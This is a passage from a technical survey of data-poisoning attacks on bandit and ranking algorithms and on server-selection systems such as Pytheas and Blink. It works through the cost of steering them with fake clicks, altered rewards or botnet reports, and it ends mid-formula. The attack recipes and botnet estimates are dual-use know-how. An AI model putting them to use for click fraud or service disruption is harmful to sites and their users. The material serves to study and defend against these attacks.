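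The attacker needs to change few rewards because it acts only when the algorithm picks an arm other than the target, and a successful attack makes those rounds rare. Suppose the means are again 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and B is the target. If the attacker turns a third of A's ones into zeros, A appears to have a mean of 0.4. UCB with the intervals above then pulls A at most about 2,000 times in a million rounds, and the attacker changes about 400 rewards. If the attacker instead raises B's mean to 0.7 and leaves A alone, UCB picks B almost every time, and keeping B's average up takes about 200,000 changes. In simulations of both strategies by Jun and colleagues, the total change to the rewards also grew in proportion to T when the attacker raised the target, but with log T when it lowered the rival.

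An attacker who knows the true means can subtract slightly more than the gap each time. Jun and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know them and has to estimate them from the same rewards the algorithm sees. Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker waits until the algorithm explores another arm, then subtracts just enough to put that arm's average below the target's, with a safety margin for estimation error. The algorithm then picks the target whenever it chooses the arm with the best average. If the probability of exploring falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the current round, the number of exploration rounds grows in proportion to log T, and so does the total amount the attacker subtracts.

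With a fixed ε, the total change the attacker must make to the rewards grows in proportion to T instead, because the algorithm never stops exploring. On the news page with ε at 0.1 and ten million visitors, the algorithm would keep showing article A to about a million of them. The attacker would have to delete about one click per hundred of those displays, or 10,000 clicks. The site would lose about 90,000 clicks, which is still nine for every one deleted.

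UCB returns to an arm when its interval is wide enough, so the attacker has to push the averages of the other arms further down. Jun and colleagues prove that if the attacker keeps each of them below the target's average by a margin Δ₀ plus an allowance for error, UCB pulls each one at most

2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) log T

times, where σ measures how widely the rewards scatter. With a margin of σ and ten million rounds, the limit is 147 pulls. Doubling the margin cuts it to 38. A larger margin costs more per pull but saves pulls, and an attacker who knows T in advance does best with a margin of about σ√(log T). The total cost then grows only with √(log T).

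The simulations used two arms with normally distributed rewards. In 10,000 rounds, epsilon-greedy picked the worse arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without an attack. Under attack, UCB picked the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without an attack.

The UCB result depends on an extreme change to a single reward. UCB pulled the better arm twice, once at the start, when this attacker does nothing, and once with an altered reward. To prevent a third pull for ten million rounds, the attacker must bring the average of those two rewards about 8.5σ below the target arm's average, so it must lower the second reward by about 17σ. If the algorithm uses σ = ½, which covers any reward between 0 and 1, the altered reward would be around −8. A click log contains only zeros and ones, so the simplest validity check would catch it. Jun and colleagues acknowledge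 that they put no limit on the size of a change and that services with bounded rewards need a new analysis.

### How low the cost can go

Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who does not know the number of rounds T in advance could also succeed by changing the rewards by a total of order √(log T). *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) proves that this is possible. The attack increases its margin for a non-target arm by 10% each time UCB pulls that arm again, so the margin soon outgrows the slowly widening confidence intervals. In ten million rounds UCB pulls each non-target arm at most 15 times, and squaring the number of rounds raises that limit only to 19. Zuo also proves the first lower bound on the total change an attack needs. With two arms, any attack that holds UCB to the worse one must change the rewards by at least an amount of order Δ + σ√(log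 T), so almost no further reduction is possible.

For epsilon-greedy with fading exploration, the minimum is of order Δ log T, which is higher over a long horizon because the attacker cannot stop random exploration and must alter the reward each time the algorithm tests the better arm. Zuo concludes that UCB, arguably the most popular bandit algorithm, is perhaps also the easiest to exploit. That ranking again depends on letting the attacker subtract any amount, since UCB is so easy to control through a few enormous changes.

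Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, describe an attack that adapts to what the algorithm does and can take over any bandit algorithm without knowing which one it is. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, adapt a general rule from earlier work. If an algorithm has regret R on clean data, some attack with a total change of order R can make its regret grow in proportion to T. An algorithm with low regret seldom tests the arms it thinks are worse, and the attacker has to alter rewards only in those tests, so an algorithm that learns faster can be misled with a smaller total change. Liu and Shroff conclude that no good stochastic algorithm can survive such an attack, but this holds only for attackers whose total change can grow in proportion to R. It doesn't rule out protection against attackers limited to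 smaller changes.

### Randomised algorithms cost more to steer but are not immune

An attacker can mislead even EXP3 and similar adversarial algorithms, which seem a natural defence because their guarantees hold for any sequence of rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) proves that the attacker can use this guarantee against the algorithm. The result covers every no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose regret grows no faster than T^α for some α below 1 (½ for EXP3). The attacker needs to know α but not which algorithm is running, and must keep every altered value between 0 and 1.

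Ma and Zhou work with losses, but the argument is the same for rewards. Suppose the target's reward is always at least a fixed amount ρ.

1. Whenever the algorithm picks another arm, the attacker changes the reward to 0. The attacker never touches the target's reward.
2. The algorithm sees only the altered rewards, so its guarantee applies to them. In the altered data the target is the best arm.
3. Each pick of another arm adds at least ρ to the regret on the altered data. Since that regret is at most M·T^α for some constant M, the algorithm can pick other arms at most M·T^α/ρ times.
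4. The attacker pays at most 1 in each of those rounds and nothing in the others, so the total cost is also at most M·T^α/ρ.

The attack therefore makes the algorithm pick the target in T − o(T) rounds while changing the rewards by only o(T) in total. The argument fails if the target often earns 0, because the attacker cannot make the other arms look worse than that. The attacker then also has to raise the target's reward slightly whenever the algorithm picks it. Against EXP3, the necessary increase shrinks with t^(−1/4), to about 0.03 after a million rounds, and the total change to the rewards grows no faster than T^(3/4). Ma and Zhou also prove that any attack that works without knowledge of the algorithm must, in some cases, change the rewards by a total of at least order T^α.

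They tested the attack on EXP3 with two arms over a million rounds. When the target always earned 0.5 and the other arm always earned 1, EXP3 picked the target in 1.5% of rounds without the attack and 98.5% with it, and the attack changed rewards by a total of about 14,500. When the target always earned 0, EXP3 still picked it in 92.4% of rounds under attack, but the total change rose to about 114,000. By comparison, the √(log T) term for UCB is below 4 over a million rounds. Steering randomised algorithms takes much larger changes to rewards, partly because they learn more slowly.

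Ma and Zhou also attacked ExpRb, a variant of EXP3 that Yang and colleagues designed to withstand corruption up to a limit set in advance. When the target earned 0.5, ExpRb picked it in 98.3% of rounds with the limit set at √T and in 63.2% with the limit set at T^0.9. Ma and Zhou acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to ExpRb, because their attacker has no fixed limit and can alter rewards by more than the algorithm was built to withstand.

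### Causing losses and promoting an item

A guarantee of low regret protects the service but may not protect the other articles or products on the site. Ma and Zhou give the example of two products that both have the highest possible click-through rate. A fair system would show them equally often. If one seller makes the system show only their product, the service loses no clicks and has no regret, but the rival's product is never shown. In another of their examples, one arm is better by 1/√T in every round over T rounds. An algorithm that always picks the worse arm then has a regret of √T, or 1,000 in a million rounds, which EXP3's guarantee allows.

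In the usual stochastic setting, the gap between arms doesn't shrink as the horizon grows, so holding the algorithm to a worse arm makes regret grow in proportion to T. An algorithm that keeps its regret low therefore also prevents the promotion. This protection weakens as the gap gets smaller. If two articles differ by 0.0001 in click-through rate, the site loses only 1,000 clicks by showing the worse one ten million times, but those displays may matter a great deal to the person who wants that article read.

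Promoting a particular arm also takes more work than harming the site. An attacker who only wants to do harm can make the best arm look worse, regardless of which arm replaces it. One who wants to promote a particular arm has to make it look better than all the others, so the amount of manipulation Zuo's attack needs grows with the number of arms.

### Acting before or after the algorithm's choice

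Liu and Shroff point out that their conclusion is the opposite of Lykouris and colleagues' because the attackers in the two papers act at different times. Lykouris and colleagues' adversary commits to its changes before the algorithm draws an arm, whereas Jun and colleagues' attacker first sees which arm was chosen. Wang and colleagues use "corruption" for changes fixed before the choice and "attack" for changes made after it.

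The order in which the adversary and the algorithm act matters only if the algorithm chooses at random. Suppose it picks arm A with probability 1% in each of 1,000 rounds. To spoil every observation of A, an adversary who acts before the choice must alter A's reward in all 1,000 rounds, while one who acts afterwards alters it only in the ten or so rounds when A is picked. UCB and active arm elimination don't choose at random, so an adversary who knows the past choices and rewards can predict the next arm. The 317-pull example therefore works in either order.

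Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker with budget C who acts after the algorithm picks an arm can cause regret of order KC in any algorithm, where K is the number of arms. To see where the factor K comes from, suppose there are ten articles, readers always click on one and never on the others, and the attacker can delete 1,000 clicks. The attacker deletes every click on the good article, so all ten look equally bad. An algorithm that tries them in turn makes 10,000 choices before the budget runs out, and 9,000 of them are wrong. An attacker who had to commit to each deletion before the algorithm made a random choice would use up the same budget in 1,000 rounds.

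The difference is larger when the algorithm doesn't know the budget. Wang and colleagues say that, for the algorithm with the best additive guarantee in their paper, a budget of order √T is enough to make regret grow in proportion to T. An adversary who acts before the choice needs a budget proportional to T for the same effect. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, these budgets are a thousand and a million.

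A client that sends false reports, like a click bot, acts after the algorithm has chosen, since it knows which server it used. A botnet that floods a server is more like an adversary that must act before the choice, because its traffic continues even when the algorithm is directing users elsewhere. To spoil occasional random tests of that server, the botnet's operator would have to keep flooding it between tests, but short bursts are enough if the tests come at predictable times.

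### What the attackers in these proofs can do

In most of these proofs, the attacker can change any reward, including those from genuine users. A click botnet can add visits of its own but cannot alter or delete a reader's click. Jun and colleagues place their attacker where the service matches each reward to the chosen arm, or where it sends the data to the module that updates the algorithm. An attacker would normally have to break into the service or work there to reach either point.

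A flood comes closer to the assumption, since it makes answers to genuine users late. Take the two servers from the earlier example, which answer 95% and 85% of requests in time. If every answer from the better server came late, active arm elimination would drop it after about 114 requests to each server, a number a busy service could pass within seconds. Avoiding that server is right while the flood lasts, but if the system never tries it again, close to a million extra answers would be late over ten million requests after the flood ends.

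Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, study a weaker attacker, who can swap the chosen arm for another but cannot write rewards. For example, when the algorithm picks one server, the attacker secretly sends the request to another. By swapping in whichever arm seems worst, the attacker can keep UCB on a target arm, and the number of swaps needed grows with log T. This method fails if the target is the worst arm, because every other arm's reward is then at least as good on average. Liu and Lai prove that no attack of this kind can keep UCB on the worst arm with only logarithmically many swaps. When there are only two arms, the attacker therefore needs more swaps than that to promote the worse one, if it can be done at all.

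Most of the proofs also treat the arms as separate, so changing one arm's rewards doesn't affect the algorithm's estimates for the others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines linear Markov decision processes, in which a learner makes several decisions in a row and estimates their value from shared features. It proves that in some of these environments, no attack with o(T) cost can force a standard learner to follow the attacker's plan in almost every episode.

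Shared features can hinder an attacker, as a one-step example shows. Suppose an algorithm predicts clicks by multiplying a weight by a single feature, whose values for three articles are 1, 2 and 3. If the true weight is positive, the article with the value 3 always has the highest prediction. An attacker trying to promote the middle article can lower the rewards of the other two. But once the algorithm mostly shows the middle article, genuine clicks on it return the estimated weight to its true value, and the third article has the highest prediction again.

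People who manipulate ratings often promote their own item. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, cite Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews. They analyse an attacker who can only add records, each with a permitted value, to the historical data that a service loads before launch. If the target item's mean reward is well above the lowest possible reward, adding order K log T records is enough to make UCB pick that item in every later round.

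If the target's mean is close to the lowest reward, the attacker needs on the order of T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3) records. As in Ma and Zhou's harder case, the attacker cannot make rivals appear worse than the lowest value, so it has to raise the target's average, and genuine data then dilute the fake successes throughout the horizon. For two arms with rewards between 0 and 1, a million rounds and σ = ½, Zeng and colleagues' formula gives about 59,000 records, about two thirds of which are favourable records for the target.

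This figure is a number of records, whereas the earlier attacks were measured by total change in reward, so the two can't be compared directly. It does imply a much larger task for a botnet than altering a single reward, as in the UCB simulation. Even this attacker has advantages that an outsider would usually lack, such as access to the clean data and knowledge of the algorithm and the horizon.

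## Experiments with fake clicks injected into recommendations and ranked lists

The bots in a click botnet can only choose whether to click on the articles the page shows them. They can't choose which articles they see, or change readers' clicks as the attackers in most of the proofs can. Even so, a few bot visits can reverse the order of two articles.

### How many visits reverse a ranking

Suppose article A has had 500 clicks and article B 400, each on 10,000 displays. The difference is more than three times the usual chance variation, so the site has good reason to rank A first. Bots then visit the page, where the site shows them both articles equally often, and they click only on B. After the bots have been shown each article 100 times, both have 500 clicks on 10,100 displays, and showing each once more puts B ahead. The attack takes 202 visits, about 1% of the traffic.

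Bots that affect only one of the articles need a different number of visits. Here, n is the number of times each article has been displayed, p_A and p_B are the articles' click-through rates, and Δ is the difference between those rates.

| What the bots do | Visits must exceed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Click on B and withhold clicks on A, equally often | nΔ for each article | 101 each, 202 in all |
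| Click on B only | nΔ/(1 − p_A) | 106 |
| Withhold clicks on A only | nΔ/p_B | 2,501 |

The second formula comes from requiring B's new rate after m fake clicks, (np_B + m)/(n + m), to exceed p_A. The third comes from requiring A's new rate, np_A/(n + m), to fall below p_B. Withheld clicks are again much less effective than fake ones, since each only adds one display to 10,000. In the 202-visit attack, the 101 visits to A reduce the number of fake clicks needed on B by just five. All three numbers grow in proportion to n, so new articles are easier targets. After 1,000 displays of each article, 11 visits to each would be enough.

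Bots rarely see both articles equally often, because the algorithm shows the leading one more. If epsilon-greedy shows A 90% of the time and B 10%, the bots need about 730 visits. They make a fake click on B in around 73 of these and withhold clicks on A in the rest.

Keeping the order reversed is harder than reversing it. After the 202 visits, B leads by 4.96% to 4.95%. The site then shows B to most readers, but they click on it only 4% of the time, so A is ahead again after about 105 of these displays. To hold B's lead, bots would have to keep clicking on it in about 1% of its displays, so the number of fake clicks needed grows with the number of visitors.

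Withholding clicks takes more effort at first, but the effect lasts longer. After 5,000 withheld clicks, A's measured rate falls to 3.3%. B, at its true rate of 4%, then stays ahead until the site has shown A to another 10,000 real readers. If epsilon-greedy shows A to one reader in ten, that takes 100,000 visitors.

### Adding fake records to a bandit's data

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, base their attacks on this lasting effect. Their attacker cannot change genuine records but can add fake ones, each consisting of an arm and a reward. In their example, someone registers fake accounts on a restaurant app and posts reviews. The algorithm treats a fake record like any other, so each one changes the arm's average reward and adds one to both the arm's count and the round counter.

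Every fake reward must lie within the range the service accepts, such as 0 or 1 for clicks. The attacker's goal is still to make the algorithm pick a target arm almost every time, but now the number of fake records must also grow more slowly than T. In a stricter version, the attacker can add at most f records for an arm at once and must then wait before adding more.

The model lets the attacker give feedback on items the system did not recommend, just as a fake account can review any restaurant in an app. A click botnet can't do this, because bots on a news page can respond only to the articles the page displays. Bots can easily withhold clicks on A while the site often shows it, but once the site rarely shows A, they have few chances to push it down further.

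Against UCB, the basic attack has four steps:

1. Wait until UCB has picked a rival of the target log(T)/δ₀² times, where δ₀ is a number the attacker chooses.
2. Take the target's average reward and subtract one allowance for estimation error and another, 3σδ₀, for UCB's exploration bonus. The result is a threshold, ℓ.
3. Add records with the lowest permitted reward until the rival's average is no higher than ℓ.
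4. Do the same for every other rival.

For each rival, the attacker adds n × (average − ℓ) / (ℓ − lowest reward) fake records, where n is the number of picks in step 1, the average is the rival's, and ℓ is the threshold. For a million rounds and δ₀ = 0.2, step 1 takes 346 picks. If the rival's average is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.2, the attacker adds 1,038 zeros. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 raises that to 5,190, because each added zero lowers the average by less than the one before.

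The version of UCB in the paper picks the arm with the highest value of average + 3σ√(log t / n), where t is the current round and n is the number of records for that arm. The logarithm grows so slowly that UCB can go a very long time without picking an arm with a low average. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with high probability, UCB does not pick a suppressed rival again before round exp(nδ₀²). With 346 records, this bound is just over a million rounds, so one batch per rival is enough, and the total number of fake records grows only with log T.

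A large batch of bad reviews might set off an alarm, so under the stricter timing rule the attacker adds a small batch, calculates how long it will keep UCB from choosing the rival, and adds the next batch before that time runs out. The total number of fake records is provably of the same order. The attacker can also mix in some better rewards to make the records look natural, as long as the average of the fake records stays below ℓ, but this takes more records. A botnet could do the same by having its bots occasionally click on the rival article.

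The analysis also covers Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy. With a fixed ε, the amount of fake feedback an attacker needs again grows in proportion to T, here because random picks keep adding genuine rewards that pull the false average back up. Zeng and colleagues point out a similar effect when the algorithm receives genuine feedback on an arm it didn't pick.

The test on UCB used ten films chosen at random from MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, with the least popular as the target. A computer drew a success or a failure for each pick according to the film's average in the data. Over a million rounds, UCB picked the target an average of 99.68% of the time across 20 runs, under both the basic attack and the version with batches of at most ten. The attacker waits for 346 picks of each of the nine other films, and these 3,114 picks account for nearly all of the remaining 0.32%.

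When a comparison attack added the same fake records at random times, UCB picked the target in only 0.02% of rounds, probably because a popular film soon has so many genuine records that later fake ones hardly change its average. The high success rate therefore depends on timing. To get the timing right, the attacker has to know how often the algorithm has picked each arm and with what results, which the public page doesn't show.

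The settings of this test also rule out most news articles as targets. With σ = ½ and δ₀ = 0.2, the allowance for the exploration bonus is 0.3. The allowance for estimation error is about 0.32 if the target has been picked as often as the rival. The target's success rate must then be above 62%, because otherwise the threshold is below zero and no number of zeros can bring a rival down to it. For an article with a click-through rate of 4%, the attacker would need a δ₀ below 0.027, and would therefore have to wait for more than 19,400 displays of every rival in a run of a million rounds.

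The theorem requires an even larger gap between the target's mean and the lowest permitted reward. With the same settings, the gap would have to be about 5.7, which is impossible when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Zeng and colleagues say a weaker condition is enough if it holds at the moment of injection, and they report that all the attacks in the test were feasible.

The result for Thompson sampling looks more alarming but has little bearing on clicks, because the fake rewards must have been far below zero. The ten arms had mean rewards from 0.45 to 0.9, and the algorithm picked the worst one in 99.99% of a million rounds after an average of 17.65 fake records. Rewards between 0 and 1, such as clicks, cannot produce this result. The attacker in this test waits until each rival arm has been picked 14 times. Lowering the averages of just the two best arms from 0.9 and 0.85 to 0.45 would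 then take about 27 fake rewards of zero.

UCB's exploration bonus also limits the effect of withheld clicks. Over ten million rounds with σ = ½, an article that gets no clicks falls behind one with a steady 4% click rate only after about 20,700 displays. The 2,501 withheld clicks in the first example are enough only against a rule that compares averages without such a bonus.

For even less popular targets, the most efficient method also includes fake successes for the target, as in the 2026 pre-launch attack by Zeng and colleagues. By their formula, with two articles and ten million rounds, this applies when the target's click-through rate is below about 1.9%.

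### How a click affects a whole list

News pages and shops usually show lists, and readers are less likely to notice items further down. Algorithms that learn to rank from clicks therefore need a click model, which is an assumption about how people read the list. In the position-based model, readers look at each position with a fixed probability. The chance of a click is that probability multiplied by the item's attractiveness, which is the chance that a reader who looks at the item will click it. If half of all readers look at the second position, an article with an attractiveness of 4% gets a click 2% of the times it appears there.

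The cascade model assumes that the reader starts at the top, clicks on the first attractive item and stops. If item A is first with an attractiveness of 5% and item B is second with 4%, B's chance of a click is 0.95 × 4%, or 3.8%. The algorithm learns nothing about items below the click because the model assumes the reader never looked at them.

These assumptions change how much a bot can achieve. PBM-UCB, a version of UCB for the position-based model, corrects its display counts for position. If half of readers look at a position, it counts 10,000 displays there as 5,000. Bots then need 52 fake clicks to raise B's estimated attractiveness from 4% to above 5%, rather than the 106 they would need if all 10,000 displays counted.

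Under the cascade model, when a bot clicks on B below A, the algorithm also counts A as seen and rejected. One visit therefore has the same effect as two in the first example. If both estimates are based on 10,000 displays that readers looked at, reversing the order takes 101 visits instead of 202. If B is above A, the bot's click gives no information about A, and the attack takes 106 visits.

Published attacks on ranking algorithms give the attacker more control than this. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the attacker sees the list and the reader's clicks, and can change the clicks before the algorithm receives them. The paper first deals with the restriction that a click must be either 0 or 1, which earlier attacks avoided by allowing any number as a reward. If the attack calls for subtracting 0.3 from a click, the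 attacker has to delete the whole click or do nothing. Deleting clicks too readily changes more of them than necessary, while doing nothing may let a rival item recover. If the attack calls for subtracting more than 1, or the reader didn't click, the attacker can't make the required change at all.

Their solution is to aim at an older, more cautious estimate of the target's average. The attacker updates this estimate only in rounds where it can bring the rival far enough below the target with a valid change. Zuo and colleagues prove that the attacker can then always keep to the estimate by deleting clicks or leaving them alone. With high probability, UCB picks each rival at most

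1 + (3/Δ₀²) log T

times, where Δ₀ is the margin the attacker keeps between the rival and the target. With a margin of 0.1 and a million rounds, the limit is about 4,100 picks. An article with a click-through rate of 4% leaves no room for that margin, because the rival's average cannot go below zero. With a margin of 0.03, the limit is about 46,000.

If a page shows ten items, the algorithm has to fill nine places besides the target's, so an attacker who deletes clicks on everything else would have to keep deleting them indefinitely. In the attack by Zuo and colleagues, the attacker chooses enough random items to fill the list alongside the target and suppresses only the items outside this group. The attack succeeds if the target appears anywhere in the list, even in last place. Against PBM-UCB, the limit on how often the algorithm picks an item outside the group grows with the inverse square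 of the probability that readers look at the last position. If a quarter of readers look there, the limit is sixteen times as high as it would be if everyone did.

Under the cascade model, deleting a click on a rival can also hurt the target. Suppose the rival is first, the target is second, and the reader clicks on the rival. If the attacker deletes that click, the algorithm counts both items as seen and rejected. Against CascadeUCB, the version of UCB for this model, the attacker therefore moves the click to the next item down the list that belongs to the attacker's chosen group. A bot doesn't face this problem because it can click on the target itself.

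Zuo and colleagues tested the attacks against two algorithms, PBM-UCB and CascadeUCB, over 100,000 rounds with simulated clicks. One set of tests used 16 invented items in lists of eight, with click probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other used 100 films from MovieLens in lists of ten. Deleting every click on items other than the target failed against both algorithms, although the number of deleted clicks kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Deleting every click on items outside the chosen group put the target in the list about as often as the more careful attack did, but required more changes. Against PBM-UCB, the careful attack changed 50% fewer clicks in the tests with invented items and 40% fewer in those with films. Against CascadeUCB, it changed about 30% fewer with invented items and more than 50% fewer with films.

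The proof for CascadeUCB gives little information about news pages. Its limit on how often the algorithm recommends an outside item involves dividing by the product of the highest click probabilities, one for each place in the list except the last. For a list of five articles with click probabilities of 5%, that product is about six in a million. With a margin of 0.03 and ten million rounds, the limit is more than 30 billion recommendations. That is far more than the number of rounds, so the theorem doesn't show that the attack works in this case, although it may.

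In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) try to move a target item to first place in the list. One of their attacks rewrites clicks only during an early phase, when the attacker reports a click on the target whenever it is in the list and no click on anything else.

This attack works against BatchRank, which sorts items into groups once it has enough evidence and then always keeps the better group above the worse one. For 50 items and ten million rounds, the theorem's formula gives an early phase of about 12,900 rounds. The attack also works against TopRank, which builds up judgements that one item is better than another. With lists of five items, its early phase lasts about 4,800 rounds.

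A bot that clicks only on the target produces the same data in one round as this attack does. But the proofs hold only if every visit in the early phase looks like that, so the botnet would have to supply all the traffic. A botnet might come close to this just after a small site launches a new list, but is very unlikely to on a busy homepage, where real readers would be clicking at the same time.

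Another attack by Wang and colleagues changes the list the reader sees. When the algorithm recommends an outside item, the attacker replaces it on the reader's screen with something unattractive, and the algorithm counts the missing click against the original item. The researchers suggest that a malicious browser extension could make the swap. The attack works with any click model because a real person produces the clicks. But the attacker must first add the unattractive items to the site's catalogue, and must also infect the devices of the site's actual readers.

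In simulations with 50 items and lists of five, this attack put the target first in most rounds against every algorithm tested. Under the position-based model, TopRank took almost 500 rounds to classify the target as the best item, while BatchRank took around 60,000.

### Simulated readers and well-informed attackers

The main attacks differ in what they let the attacker do, and most of them require something that a click botnet cannot do.

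| Attack | What the attacker does | What a click botnet lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fake records (Zeng and colleagues) | Adds valid records for any arm at chosen times | Access to the counts and averages, and free choice of arm |
| Changed clicks in lists (Zuo and colleagues) | Deletes or moves real readers' clicks | Control over real readers' clicks |
| Early attack, then stop (Wang and colleagues) | Sets all clicks during an early phase | Control over all visits in that phase |
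| Replaced items (Wang and colleagues) | Changes the list on readers' screens | Infected devices among the site's readers |

All the published tests described here used simulated clicks. MovieLens supplied realistic differences in popularity between films, but it records ratings, not which items a page displayed and who clicked. The success rates were also much higher than on a news page, averaging about 50% in the tests with invented items. A rival item's rate can fall much further from 50% than an article's rate can from 5%.

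The simulated items keep the same appeal throughout, while news articles lose theirs as they age. This could hinder or help an attacker. If the attacker has to wait for tens of thousands of displays, the article may be out of date before the attack begins. But if nobody will read a rival article the next day, suppressing it for a few hours may be enough.

The learners in these tests also accepted every record. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may filter or audit its data and that their model leaves out the attacker's risk of detection. If a bot filter removed nine out of ten fake visits, regardless of the article, the attack in the first example would need about 2,020 visits instead of 202. The filter would also have to keep real readers' clicks, since removing them shrinks n and makes each remaining fake click count for more.

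### Fake clicks and personalised recommendations

Research on attacks against contextual bandits started with attackers who change existing data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018) changed rewards in an algorithm's past data so that it would pick a chosen arm for a chosen context, such as a particular article for a particular kind of reader. According to Zuo and colleagues, Garcelon, Roziere and colleagues (2020) later studied attackers who change either the rewards or the features, in *Adversarial attacks on linear contextual bandits*. A botnet can't change the rewards or features in a real reader's record, but it has some control over its own features. For example, a bot that has opened hundreds of sports pages may look to the algorithm like a keen sports fan.

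Personalisation can lower the number of fake clicks an attack needs. Suppose 2% of the readers in the first example are sports fans and the site runs a separate bandit for them. Each article has had about 200 displays in this group, with ten clicks on A and eight on B. Six bot visits, three to each article, reverse the order. But with so little data, chance will often put the wrong article ahead, so a well-designed algorithm will still be exploring.

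If the algorithm uses regression instead of separate groups, a fake click has more influence when its feature values are unusual. For example, an algorithm might estimate an article's click-through rate as a weight times one feature, such as the reader's interest in sport. If 1,000 readers with a feature value of 1 see the article and 50 of them click, the estimated weight is 0.05. If ten bots with the same value then click on it, the weight rises to 60/1,010, or 0.059. If the bots' value is 3 instead, ordinary least squares gives (50 + 30)/(1,000 + 90), or 0.073, so the ten clicks raise the predicted rate for ordinary readers by more than twice as much. A site can reduce this effect by capping extreme feature values.

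Large recommenders are more complicated than either example. Aureus, the system at Onet.pl, mixes segmented bandits with other models, so a fake click may affect several predictions or hardly change the final list. Zeng and colleagues leave contextual bandits as an open problem. Their model also omits user identities and collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of similar people. Their figures for fake records therefore cannot be used to calculate how many bots it would take to change the recommendations on a site like Onet.pl.

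## What denial-of-service traffic does to systems that learn which server to use

A news site could delete any fake clicks it recognised. But a service that learns which server to use can't delete every bad measurement, because it would then keep sending users to a flooded server that doesn't answer.

### How Pytheas chooses for a group of viewers

Pytheas, the video system that Jiang and colleagues presented in 2017, is a useful example because researchers have published both its design and an analysis of how to attack it. Earlier systems predicted the quality of each server or CDN from recent sessions. *CFA*, by Jiang, Sekar and colleagues, describes one that reduced buffering time by 32% and raised the bitrate (the amount of data per second of video) by 12% compared with random choice. According to *Reading notes by Yu Guan* (2017), prediction alone falls short because the data come mostly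 from options the system already considers best, so it learns little about the others, and because it updates its predictions too seldom to catch sudden changes.

Pytheas uses a learning loop instead:

1. The backend sorts viewing sessions into groups that share features such as internet provider, address range and location.
2. When someone starts a video, the frontend finds the session's group and uses a UCB rule to pick an option for it, such as a server or a bitrate.
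3. The viewer's player measures the quality of the session and reports it.
4. The frontend adds the report to the group's data, which it uses for the next choice for anyone in the group.

Grouping makes sense because viewers with the same provider in the same city often share the same bottlenecks, so one viewer's experience is good evidence of what the next viewer's will be. In a proof-of-concept deployment on CloudLab, a research testbed, Jiang and colleagues report that Pytheas improved quality by up to 31% on average, and by up to 78% at the 90th percentile of sessions, compared with a leading prediction-based system.

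Services differ widely in how much they rely on measurements. *Load Balancers Need Cheap In-Band Feedback Control* (2022) describes the rules in cloud load balancers, which spread requests over a pool of servers, as simple and static. A balancer that just divides connections evenly can't be misled by false measurements, but it also can't avoid a slow server. Google's Prequal relies on measurements much more. It probes servers and chooses among them by estimated latency and the number of requests in progress, as Wydrowski, Kleinberg and colleagues explain in *Load is not what you should balance* (2024). Wydrowski, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) reported that YouTube had already used Prequal for more than two years, with much lower error rates and far fewer very slow responses.

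Some large companies also choose network paths by performance. *Performance-Driven Internet Path Selection* (Apostolaki, Singla and Vanbever, 2020) cites Google's Espresso, which routes around temporary congestion and increased the average time between interruptions in Google's video service by 35% to 170%. For short videos, *PIRA* (2025) proposes switching between CDNs while a video is playing, whereas Pytheas and similar systems make the choice on the server side. Reacting faster helps users when a server really fails, but also gives an attacker more chances to trigger a switch.

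### False reports from inside a group

Meier, Holterbach and colleagues (2019) point out in *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* that an attacker who controls several clients in a Pytheas group can worsen the service for everyone else in it. In their example, a botnet reports low throughput and poor quality, and the system lowers the video quality for the whole group. The attacker can often work out who belongs to a group, because membership depends on features such as location and address range. A botnet of home devices also has the advantage of using the same internet providers as the viewers.

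A few bots can change the system's choice if two servers perform almost equally well. Suppose viewers in a group have a good session 95% of the time on server A and 90% of the time on server B, and the system compares plain averages. If bots send a share f of the reports about A and always report failure, A's average is 0.95 × (1 − f), which falls below B's 0.90 once f exceeds 5.3%. If bots also send the same share of the reports about B and always report success, 4.8% is enough. In a group with only 200 recent reports on each server, that means ten bots per server. A UCB bonus would change these numbers somewhat.

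An attacker on the network path can affect the server choice for a whole group without controlling any clients, by dropping packets for some members so that their honest reports get worse. Meier and colleagues also describe an attacker who slows traffic to one CDN site and prioritizes traffic to the others. Whole groups of viewers then switch sites and may overload the one they move to.

Meier and colleagues argued from the design of Pytheas that these attacks are possible but didn't run them, so nobody knows how many bots a real deployment would tolerate or how quickly a group would recover. They suggested that Pytheas could check how quality varies within a group, but they didn't test that either.

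A service may lose some of its users after even a short attack. Meier and colleagues cite an experiment at Google in which people who got much slower search results made fewer searches, even after the speed returned to normal. A reward based only on whether each request succeeds does not include this loss.

### A simulated attack on Blink

Meier and colleagues did test an attack on another system, Blink, which quickly reroutes traffic when a network path fails. When packets get lost, the sender transmits them again, so Blink treats a sudden rise in retransmissions as a sign of failure. It watches a small sample of flows (streams of packets between two machines) for each block of destination addresses. The version Meier and colleagues attacked samples 64 flows per block and reroutes the traffic if half of them retransmit.

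An attacker can easily fake retransmissions but first has to get enough flows into the sample. Blink replaces a flow when it ends or stays silent for two seconds, and replaces the entire sample every 8.5 minutes. The attacker's flows never go silent, so each one that enters the sample stays there until the next full replacement, while genuine flows keep leaving. Meier and colleagues give the probability that a malicious flow occupies a given place in the sample after t seconds as

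p = 1 − (1 − q)^(t/t_R),

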